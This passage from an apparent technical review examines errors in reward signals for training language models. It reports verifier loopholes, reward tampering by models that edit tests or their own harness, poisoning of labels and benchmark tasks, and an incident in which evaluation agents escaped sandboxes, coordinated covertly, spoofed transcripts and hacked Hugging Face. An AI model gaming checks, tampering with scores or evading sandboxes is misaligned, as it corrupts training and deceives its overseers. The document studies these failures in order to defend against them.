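$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

Suppose two of eight outputs are correct, so correct outputs have an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If four wrong outputs contain "python", its conditional advantage is −0.58. If "Certainly" appears in both correct outputs and two wrong ones, its conditional advantage is $(2 \times 1.73 - 2 \times 0.58)/4 \approx 0.58$. A positive value means the trigger correlates with correct outputs.

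They then chose three-token trigger phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's outputs. They trained one model per phrase, covering 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. Four examples show the range of outcomes.

| Phrase that the verifier always accepts | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Oracle reward after training |
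|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread together with correct working and led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare at the start. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. For example, the model trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its prompt instead of solving the problem. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, as when the model trained on "let me verify" dropped the phrase and learned almost normally.

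The verifier always gives a trigger phrase full reward, so a harmful phrase disappears only if correct answers spread first. That is presumably why the initial frequency matters. The margin can be small, since "reason step by" was only about twice as common as "let me verify". Gupta and Joshi say the loss follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency, but the four examples don't fit this. "To the result" had the largest product but a moderate loss, while "reason step by" had a smaller product but ended in collapse.

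The software team could calculate conditional advantage before training by having engineers judge a sample of fixes, but it would first have to suspect a particular trigger. The experiment also covers only a narrow range of frequencies, so it doesn't show what happens with a trick that appears once in 10,000 outputs.

### Mixing in an oracle

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty verifier with the exact one at regular intervals. For errors that cause a plateau, using the exact verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For "python", occasional exact steps only slowed the collapse, and every second step had to use the exact verifier to prevent it.

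The policy usually kept the trigger even in the runs that recovered. It learned to combine the trigger with correct working, which both verifiers accept. The faulty verifier then accepts everything, so the policy learns only from the exact steps.

This is expensive when the oracle is a group of human experts. With 256 outputs per step over 500 steps, they would make 12,800 judgements if they reviewed one step in ten, and 64,000 if they reviewed every second step. If the team stopped the expert reviews after the policy had recovered, the policy's outputs would still contain the trigger.

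### Studies that seem to disagree

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short programming exercises with controlled noise in the rewards. The average validation reward stayed within 1 point of runs without added noise at all tested noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The confidence intervals include larger losses, and the paper doesn't claim a general threshold for tolerable noise.

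Gupta and Joshi give a lower range for this work, with a loss of up to 2 points when the noise flips all the rewards in up to 15% of groups. They also report a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points when 10% of individual rewards are flipped. This difference makes sense under GRPO. Flipping all the rewards in a group of eight right answers makes them all zero, so they are still equal and the group still has no effect on training. If each reward flips separately with a 10% chance, 57% of such groups contain at least one flip. When only one reward in the group is flipped, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, although it is as good as the others.

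Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a different kind of error by replacing correct reference answers with wrong answers that a language model had produced. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered the average score over five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. On a problem with a wrong reference, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts one particular mistake, so $J$ is zero or negative there even if its average over all problems is high. A model is also likely to make these mistakes, so the policy will often produce them and be reinforced, whereas completely random reference answers would rarely match anything it produced.

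Even so, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong references were right, which makes the reported losses hard to interpret. With 10% wrong references, the loss is about as small as those Plesner and colleagues consider acceptable. At low error rates, the two papers differ more in how they describe the effect than in how large they find it.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri et al., 2025) reports that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. This appears to conflict directly with the earlier results, but part of the loss came from the training setup. As Gupta and Joshi point out, the runs had a fixed length and a penalty for drifting, each of which turns slower learning into a lower final score. The runs also left out the cap on single updates, and restoring it in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points.

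Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues (2025) in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where $J = 0$, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. A tolerance measured on one model can therefore be wrong for another, even when the errors are purely random.

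Natural false negatives seem to lower scores by a few points. A policy averaged 51.8% with an ordinary rule-based checker and 54.5% when a small model accepted right answers the checker had rejected. Quality matters more with natural judges. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues' best reward was 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

### Correcting the gradient

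If a team knows the error rates, it can try to undo their effect. The backward correction of Cai and colleagues replaces each reward by

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, an accepted output gets a reward of $0.9/0.7 \approx 1.29$ and a rejected one gets $-0.1/0.7 \approx -0.14$. A correct output, which passes 80% of the time, then has an average reward of exactly 1, and an incorrect one averages 0. The method becomes unstable as $J$ approaches zero. With error rates of 45% in both directions, the corrected rewards are 5.5 and −4.5, and chance dominates the updates.

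The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, $\rho^-$. It weights the update for an accepted output by $\rho^-$ and for a rejected one by $\rho^- - 1$, here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight for a right output is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$. For a wrong output, it is $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$, which is $-J$. On average, the update directly lowers only the probability of wrong outputs, and right outputs gain the probability that wrong ones lose.

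A team can estimate the false negative rate during training by sending some of the rejected outputs to a second verifier. Suppose the first verifier accepts 400 of 1,000 outputs. The team sends 60 of the 600 rejected outputs to the second verifier, which accepts 6. That suggests 60 of the 600 are correct, which gives a false negative rate of $60/460 \approx 13\%$. The estimate assumes that all 400 accepted outputs are correct and that the second verifier makes no mistakes.

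Neither correction has any effect if the team feeds the new rewards straight into GRPO. Both replace 0 and 1 with two other numbers in the same order, and GRPO's standardisation converts these to the original advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after that step and don't divide them by the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that their correction exactly restores the clean signal for Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For ordinary GRPO, their correction is only approximate because they have to estimate the clean standard deviation from noisy rewards.

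Correcting for errors in real verifiers has produced modest gains. Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which used false negative rates estimated during training, improved four models by 1.4 to 2.4 points over an uncorrected rule-based checker. It isn't clear that the gain came from undoing errors. When a second verifier's verdicts were used directly as rewards, without the correction, three of the four models did worse than with the rule-based checker. Random errors also leave the direction of the signal unchanged, so a correction mainly changes the size of the steps. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

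A test with artificial errors raises the same doubt. Cai and colleagues set the false positive rate to 20% and made the false negative rate depend on the answer's format, at 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score over six benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6% with uncorrected training, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. However, $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format, so the uncorrected run should have improved, if slowly. Something else in the setup must have contributed to its decline, and the corrected runs may have avoided that problem for reasons unrelated to the error rates. A run with the same changed step sizes and no errors would help separate the two effects.

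Both corrections also assume that the errors are random given whether the output is correct. Cai and colleagues show that otherwise a bias remains that depends on how closely the errors follow features the policy controls. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong reference answers, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the references helped.

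No such formula can fix an exploitable error. In the three-round example, a correct fix that passes and a fix that hides the bug both get a reward of 1, so any correction that uses only the reward gives them the same corrected value. Telling them apart requires looking at the fixes. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against an exploitable error.

### How far the evidence reaches

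Most of the evidence that training tolerates errors in the signal comes from Qwen models and from mathematics. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 used Qwen models. Qwen's mathematics models can improve even when rewards carry no information, so they may appear to tolerate errors well because they improve regardless of the reward. The trained policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run or a single pair of policy and judge.

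The evidence for collapse has the opposite weakness, because Egashira and colleagues planted simple triggers that always worked, in a task where they could measure everything. Natural verifiers make several kinds of error at once, which can interact unpredictably. When the researchers combined the rule against English with the reward for "Certainly", and gave the rejection priority, Qwen switched to Chinese, never used "Certainly" and was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same two rules.

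The review found audits of graders for agents that work through long tasks, such as a coding model fixing a real bug, but no training studies. So the software team can't take a safe error rate from this literature. It would have to measure false positives and false negatives separately on its own policy's fixes, and repeat the measurement as the policy changes.

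## Who can tamper with the signal?

A test suite's measured error rates apply only while that suite does the scoring. If a fix can change the tests or the recorded result, those rates may describe a suite that no longer determines what the policy learns.

The team can often tell tampering from an ordinary scoring error by scoring the same fix again with an untouched copy of the suite. If a wrong fix passes again, the suite has an error, possibly an exploitable one. If the fix now fails, something probably interfered with the first score. (A test that fails at random can also change its verdict, so one repeat isn't conclusive.)

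### Points of access

A score and its effect on training depend on the task, the reference answer, the evaluator's code, the stored score and the training data. An auditor checks who can read each one and who can write to it. The table shows this access for a careless first version of the bug-fixing loop, which keeps the bug report, tests and results in the workspace where the model edits code.

| | Developers | Labellers | Users | Outsiders | Policy |
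|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report | Read, write | Read | Write | Write, if anyone can file one | Read, write |
| Reference fix | Read, write | Read | – | Read, if it is online | Read, if it can go online |
| Test code | Read, write | – | – | Write, through packages the tests import | Read, write |
| Stored score | Read, write | Write | Write, as ratings | – | Read, write |
| Training data | Read, write | Write, through labels | Write, through ratings | Write, through public code | Write, through accepted fixes |

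The loop needs some of this access, because users have to be able to report bugs and accepted fixes have to become training data. But the policy doesn't need write access to the bug report, the tests or the score. Read access can also compromise the signal, as it did on SWE-Bench Pro, where it let a model copy reference solutions.

### Why an agent can't detect corruption from its rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what an agent can learn when its rewards may be wrong. Their agent moves between a finite number of states. Each state $s$ has a true reward $r^*(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

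$$r(s) = C_s\big(r^*(s)\big),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ can turn the true reward in that state into any other value. In an uncorrupted state, $C_s$ returns the true reward unchanged. The researchers measure regret, which is the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the environment.

If every corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any agent could suffer. The proof pairs each environment with its opposite, where the true reward is $1 - r^*(s)$ and the corruption function is $C'_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The agent observes the same reward in both environments, because $C'_s(1-r^*(s)) = C_s(r^*(s))$, so it behaves the same way in both. At each step its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1, so a higher reward in one means an equally lower reward in the other.

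Suppose the coding model can end in one of four workspace states. In A it has repaired the bug, in B it has changed nothing, in C it has repaired only part of the bug, and in D it has repaired nothing but altered the tests. The true rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The model observes rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 because each state is scored with its own copy of the tests.

Even given that at most one workspace gives a false score, the model can't determine the true rewards. All four scores could be right, or any one of them could be wrong, which leaves five possibilities. In one of them D is the only good workspace, and in another A is. If any number of scores could be false, all 16 combinations of zeros and ones would remain possible.

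An agent designed to maximise true reward, treating observed rewards only as evidence about it, can still be misled by corrupted rewards. Everitt and colleagues show that when two or more states may be corrupt, there are environments where this agent does as badly as one that maximises observed reward. With four potentially corrupt states, both can lose 0.75 per step out of a possible 1.

### Feedback from somewhere else

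The problem arises when the agent can learn a state's reward only while in that state. If the state inflates the reward, the agent has no observations from elsewhere to check it against. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled when the agent can also learn a state's reward from other states. In the example, the team could decouple the feedback by scoring each of the four fixes with all four copies of the tests.

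| Copy of the tests | Fix A | Fix B | Fix C | Fix D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From D (altered) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model originally saw only the diagonal. In the whole table, three copies reject fix D and one accepts it. If at most one copy is corrupt, the majority must be right, and the true rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

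If at most $q$ states are corrupt, an agent that can reach every state can learn all the true rewards when it observes each reward from more than $2q$ states. One state is enough if the designers know it isn't corrupt. So the team needs either one copy of the tests that the policy can't reach, or at least five copies if the policy might alter two. One protected copy is usually simpler.

The result assumes that corruption depends on where the agent makes the observation, not on what it observes. The result doesn't help with gaps in test coverage, because a wrong fix that the original tests miss passes all four copies.

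### Tampering inherited from a teacher

Language models can learn to tamper with the signal. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) cites Denison and colleagues' 2024 study of reward tampering among the work on models that modify reward code, guard tests or protected files. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) traces how the behaviour can pass from one model to another.

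The experiment uses a number puzzle in which the model writes an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. The model can edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test. The proxy reward is whether the test passes. The true reward is whether the expression solves the original problem, which the researchers compute separately and never show to the model.

Two of eight models learned to tamper when trained with the proxy reward alone. The researchers first fine-tuned each of the other six on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes tampered when it couldn't solve a problem. They followed common practice and kept every solution that passed its test, so about 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions they kept, or roughly 190, had passed by tampering.

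Gupta and Joshi found that two of the six models tampered heavily during reinforcement learning after this fine-tuning. At their peak, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B tampered in 80–90% of outputs. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly tampered at all. All six tampered at a rate near zero when reinforcement learning began. A team that tested its model just after fine-tuning would have found nothing wrong, because tampering was too rare to notice until the reward made it common.

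The fine-tuning data also affected what the models tampered with. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose fine-tuning data included the hacked solutions, almost always interfered with the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to tamper without them, made the problem easier instead. The table of access points lists these two kinds of tampering in separate rows.

The hacking carried over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models some of the tests for HumanEval's programming problems and hid the rest. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a monitoring model classified 3% of the solutions that passed the visible tests as hacked before any of this training, and 38% after it. The monitor agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels (kappa of 0.60 to 0.81), but its errors alone would not easily explain such a large increase.

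Tampering attempts can also return after they seem to have stopped. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Wu and colleagues in which the policy could overwrite its evaluator. Its attempts failed at first and became rarer, but later they succeeded and became dominant. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended with a hacking rate of 99.9% and solved 1.2% of problems on the first try. A decline in attempts is therefore weak evidence that a policy has stopped trying to tamper.

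### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Self-improving agents that edit their own code have more opportunity to tamper, because that code may run the evaluation, record the results or choose which version to keep. Wang and colleagues had a language model audit the published runs of four such systems and of ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace but not its own harness.

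| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings carried by the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps versions that do well on a benchmark. About 30% of its findings concerned how results are recorded. In this system and in HyperAgents, some changes from the first ten iterations remained in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations.

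These rates probably overstate deliberate, or even harmful, tampering. Wang and colleagues count any edit that breaks one of seven obligations, including complete records and correct attribution of results, whether or not it helped the agent's score. In a test on planted edits, the auditor located 74.9% of the tampering but wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one edit in 48% of iterations with ten harmless edits. The harmless test edits were designed to resemble tampering, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. However, the researchers checked only a sample of the auditor's findings on real edits by hand.

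The persistence results are also hard to interpret without a comparison to harmless early edits, which may survive just as long because nothing removes them. Even so, a fault in the recording code can affect every later decision about which agent to keep, so an early mistake there could do more harm than a wrong score for one fix.

### Poisoned feedback from other people

Labellers, users and outsiders can tamper through the feedback they are supposed to provide. If a share $p$ of honest comparisons prefers fix A to fix B, an attacker who always votes for B can reverse the overall preference by supplying more than

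$$1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

of the labels. That is 29% when honest people prefer A 70% of the time, but only 4% when they prefer it 52% of the time.

An attacker's influence depends on their share of the labels on the targeted topic. Suppose 200 of 100,000 comparisons concern a security precaution, and 140 of them favour taking it. An attacker who adds 81 labels against it reverses the majority with less than 0.1% of all labels. A reward model might resist this by generalising from other topics, or it might spread the damage to them. The team can make the attack harder by limiting how many labels each account supplies on one topic, but limiting each account's share of the whole dataset would do little.

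Researchers disagree about whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more. Khalifa and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that a fixed number is enough, however large the dataset, but argue that the share matters for their own smaller models. They built sets of 2,000 solutions with 5%, 10% or 20% hacked, and models trained on the 5% sets started tampering latest. But because the sets were all the same size, the number of hacked solutions rose with the share, from 100 to 400, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the number from that of the share.

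In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B tampered in less than 20% of outputs after seeing about 190 hacked solutions among 15,599. In another, it tampered in about 80% after seeing 100 among 2,000. The second set had fewer hacked solutions but a larger effect, and they made up 5% of the data rather than about 1%. This supports, for one model, the claim that the share of hacked solutions matters. However, the larger set also gave the model much more practice at solving the puzzle honestly, which may explain some of the difference.

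An attacker can also tamper with the signal through the tasks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on HyperAgents, a system that edits both an agent and the procedure for improving it. Poisoned benchmark tasks led the system to give its agent a lasting instruction to skip a standard security check. The attacker needed no access to the agent's code, because the system added the instruction itself. Later versions of the agent inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark.

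### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit security vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to work in separate sandboxes without internet access. Instead, they communicated with each other, got online and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour back to training runs in May. Agents facing tasks they could not complete began leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages. By 26 May some had reached the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff linked it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. Staff took the package service offline on 5 July, after agents had gained administrator access to it, and resumed cyber evaluations two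 days later. Agents soon found another way to exchange messages, and they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. The agents then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and some 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

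Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the evaluation in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report describes agents inferring that Hugging Face might host solutions. According to noze's summary, METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. Both accounts could be true, for different agents or on different days. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the answer key stops agents from copying answers but doesn't protect a scorer that they can study and influence.

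The incident took place during evaluation, so it doesn't show a model gaining training reward by attacking Hugging Face. Training may still have contributed. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained while the earlier board and internet access were open. If using them had helped agents complete tasks, training would have reinforced that use, but the timing alone doesn't prove this happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for investigators to ask whether specific training runs reinforced such behaviour.

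The outside investigation wasn't set up to answer that question because it didn't cover May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the investigation covered 7 to 13 July, but Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a start date of 26 June. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI itself concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

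### Separating access

The first safeguard is to remove write access that the model doesn't need. Khalifa and colleagues recommend separating the solution files a model can edit from read-only verifiers. In their environment, locking the test file would have stopped the model that changed the test but not the one that changed the problem. The task and the stored score also need to be read-only.

In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, agents and their evaluators can evolve, but the code that runs the search and records scores stays fixed. Iacob and colleagues also split the tasks into three sets. The part of the system that edits agents can request results only on training tasks. The system uses separate validation tasks to choose which agents and evaluators to keep, and it doesn't use the final test tasks during the search. This limits what an agent can learn about the tasks that determine whether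 it is kept.

Separate sandboxes protect less if they share a component. OpenAI's sandboxes used one package service, and many workloads had the same credentials for it. The number of corrupt observation points, in Everitt and colleagues' terms, could then jump from one to many, so a majority vote among agents or their evaluators would have given little protection. OpenAI lists independent security controls among its lessons from the incident.

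### Keeping independent logs

A log helps detect tampering only if the policy can't write to it. According to noze, 7% of the agent transcripts that METR examined were spoofed, so the agents' own accounts can't serve as the only record. The software team should have a separate process record every file change and score, and keep the original fixes so that it can rescore them.

A team can check for tampering by rescoring a random sample of accepted fixes with a protected copy of the tests. If 1.2% of accepted fixes involve tampering, as in the o4-mini data, a sample of 250 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one tampered fix. The team also has to act on what it finds. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the evaluation continue.

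### Filtering and penalties

Khalifa and colleagues tested several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The best used the true reward to identify and remove every hacked solution before fine-tuning. Tampering then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of problems, more than with any other remedy. Instructing the model not to alter the tests also reduced tampering, but with the stricter version of the instructions it solved no problems correctly.

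With filtering, the team needs the true reward only once, for a fixed set of solutions. But filtering can't help with models that discover tampering during reinforcement learning, as two of the original eight did. A filter that checks only the final answer would also keep solutions that altered the tests but were still correct, so the team should remove those too. Bug fixes have no exact true reward. Rescoring them with protected tests would remove the fixes that depended on tampering but leave those that exploit a gap in the tests.

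The researchers also tried deducting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a hacked solution. Larger deductions worked better, and the model kept improving at the puzzle. But a hacked solution still earned more than an honest failure, and with GRPO this matters most on hard problems. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in a group of eight with one hacked solution and seven failures, the hacked one has an advantage of 2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 0.25. The deduction discourages tampering only when the group also contains an honest success.

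Khalifa and colleagues recommend the deduction where filtering isn't feasible, because it requires only a detector for altered files. The same detector would justify giving hacked solutions no reward. That would amount to training on the true reward in their environment, where an answer that passes without tampering is correct, but not in the bug-fixing loop, where gaps in the tests can let a wrong fix pass without tampering.

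Another approach adds a reward learned from demonstrations. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested this, also on *Countdown-Code*, with a set of demonstrations in which 10% contained hacking. Training on the proxy alone quickly led to tampering. With the learned reward added, the model tampered very little and solved nearly as many problems as one trained on the true reward. The paper cautions that this won't always prevent hacking, because it depends on demonstrations that contain the desired behaviour. The team therefore has to protect the demonstrations too, as part of the signal.

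## Which proxy will the policy optimise?

Locked tests and protected demonstrations stop the policy from rewriting its own score, but they don't determine how it gets that score. Several strategies may satisfy the same evaluator, and training favours those that score higher than the policy's other attempts. Before training, a team can list the strategies that would score well and compare them to predict which ones the feedback will reinforce.

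### Comparing strategies

Suppose the software team samples 1,000 fixes for a group of hard bugs from the untrained coding model. The numbers are invented.

| Strategy | What it takes | Fixes that try it | Share accepted | Accepted fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the bug | Finding the cause | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Catch every exception, so that nothing crashes | A few standard lines | 40 | 50% | 20 |
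| Return the expected value for each tested input | Guessing the inputs | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| Other wrong fixes | Nothing in particular | 945 | 2% | 19 |

Returning expected values has the highest pass rate, but the model rarely tries it. Catching every exception earns the most rewards, so the model will probably learn that first. A strategy's difficulty limits both how often the model tries it and how often the attempt works.

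With GRPO, a strategy also has to pass more often than the policy's average output to become more common. The average on these bugs is about 5%, so GRPO strongly reinforces catching exceptions. On easy bugs, where the model repairs 600 of 1,000, the average is about 57%, so a trick that passes half the time becomes less common. Training with the same tests can therefore reinforce a trick on hard bugs but suppress it on easy ones.

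The list can come from reading the tests, telling a model to attack them, or examining the policy's own samples. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier before training by feeding it many unusual outputs to see which wrong ones it accepts. None of these methods guarantees a complete list.

### Which loophole comes first

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested such predictions on language-model judges that compare mathematics answers with a reference answer. These judges can accept outputs that contain no answer. One accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems. The paper defines the exposure of each of 14 such patterns as how often the starting policy produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

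The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. In six further runs, the researchers planted two patterns, and the one with higher exposure had either the lower acceptance rate or the lower frequency. Exposure gave the right prediction in all six. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern whose exposure implied fewer than about 1.9 undeserved rewards per training step of 256 outputs.

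Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where a trick that the judge accepted received about 2.6 times the advantage it received on easy ones. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

Blocking one pattern did little to prevent exploitation. When Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, the policy exploited either a different pattern or the same one as before. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern exploited originally, exploitation started only 10 and 20 steps later. Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In several runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

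The researchers had to plant the 14 patterns in the policy's fine-tuning data to produce hacking, because the original 1.5-billion-parameter policy wrote one of them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The patterns also replace the answer entirely, so a team would need conditional advantage as well for tricks that can accompany a right answer.

### When the intended solution is hard

We can compare models of different strength on the logic tasks where models listed labels instead of finding a rule. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave each model 250 hard tasks. The model had to find a rule for which trains go east, such as "trains with a red car". A checker that tests only the labels also accepts a list of the eastbound trains.

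| Model | Solved with a rule | Tasks where the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |

GPT-5 nano could rarely find a rule and usually took the shortcut, while GPT-5 almost never took it. But GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, even though it also found more rules, so lack of ability can't be the only cause. A model also has to discover the shortcut, and more reasoning may help it do so.

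Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to training with verifiable rewards, because they found no shortcuts in models trained without it. However, they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. One open model trained with verifiable rewards, OLMo-3 32B, also took no shortcuts, though a successor with more reinforcement learning took 13 shortcuts across 1,000 tasks.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the checker. With the label-only checker, the proxy and the true reward diverged around step 250, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The stricter checker renamed the trains before applying the model's rule, so a list of names failed. This kept the gap near zero.

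GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list as a rule whose conditions named individual cars. The researchers interpret this as a sign of pressure to hide the shortcut. It could also be an attempt to follow the instructions, which asked for a rule.

### Biases planted in a judge

Rubric judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to trace a hack to its cause. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced one bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench). A clean judge scored each answer, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. They considered hacking to have started when the feature was common among high-scoring answers and the bonus had created a clear gap between the two scores.

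| Feature that earns the bonus | VerInstruct: first step of hacking | VerInstruct: odds ratio | HealthBench: first step of hacking | HealthBench: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 91 | 0.91 |
| Blessing phrases | Never | – | 68 | 1.02 |
| A fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 | Never | – |
| Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers. Within each dataset, the policy took longer to find biases with lower odds ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that features of good answers spread along with those answers at first, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. With three exploited biases per dataset, chance alone would produce this order in both datasets about one time in 36.

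The policy did not exploit two of the eight planted biases in runs of this length. The researchers suspect that the features were too rare in those tasks and that the policy might have found them with longer training.

A bias that is easy to find may still be hard to use. When asked for each feature, the untrained model produced the fixed layout 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. The layout also spread most slowly once hacking began. Self-praise appeared late but reduced performance on medical questions the most. The model that learned it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 42.8 before any training.

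Judges can fail this way without a planted bias. Gupta and Joshi report that one policy ended up writing "Thought Process:" instead of an answer in 94% of its outputs. In another study, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Training the judge on the strings that had fooled it prevented the collapses, but a new search found strings that still fooled it 9% to 31% of the time.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects such hacking by grading the same outputs every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is more lenient, but a widening gap suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge. This check fails if both judges have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where policies trained against reasoning judges also got undeservedly high scores from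 the stronger judge used to check them.

### Why unhackable proxies are rare

A team might hope to avoid all this by choosing a proxy that can't mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed how much that requires. Write $Q(\pi)$ for a policy's average intended reward and $\tilde Q(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

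$$\tilde Q(\pi') > \tilde Q(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad Q(\pi') < Q(\pi).$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the intended reward. Whether a proxy is unhackable depends on which policies are possible.

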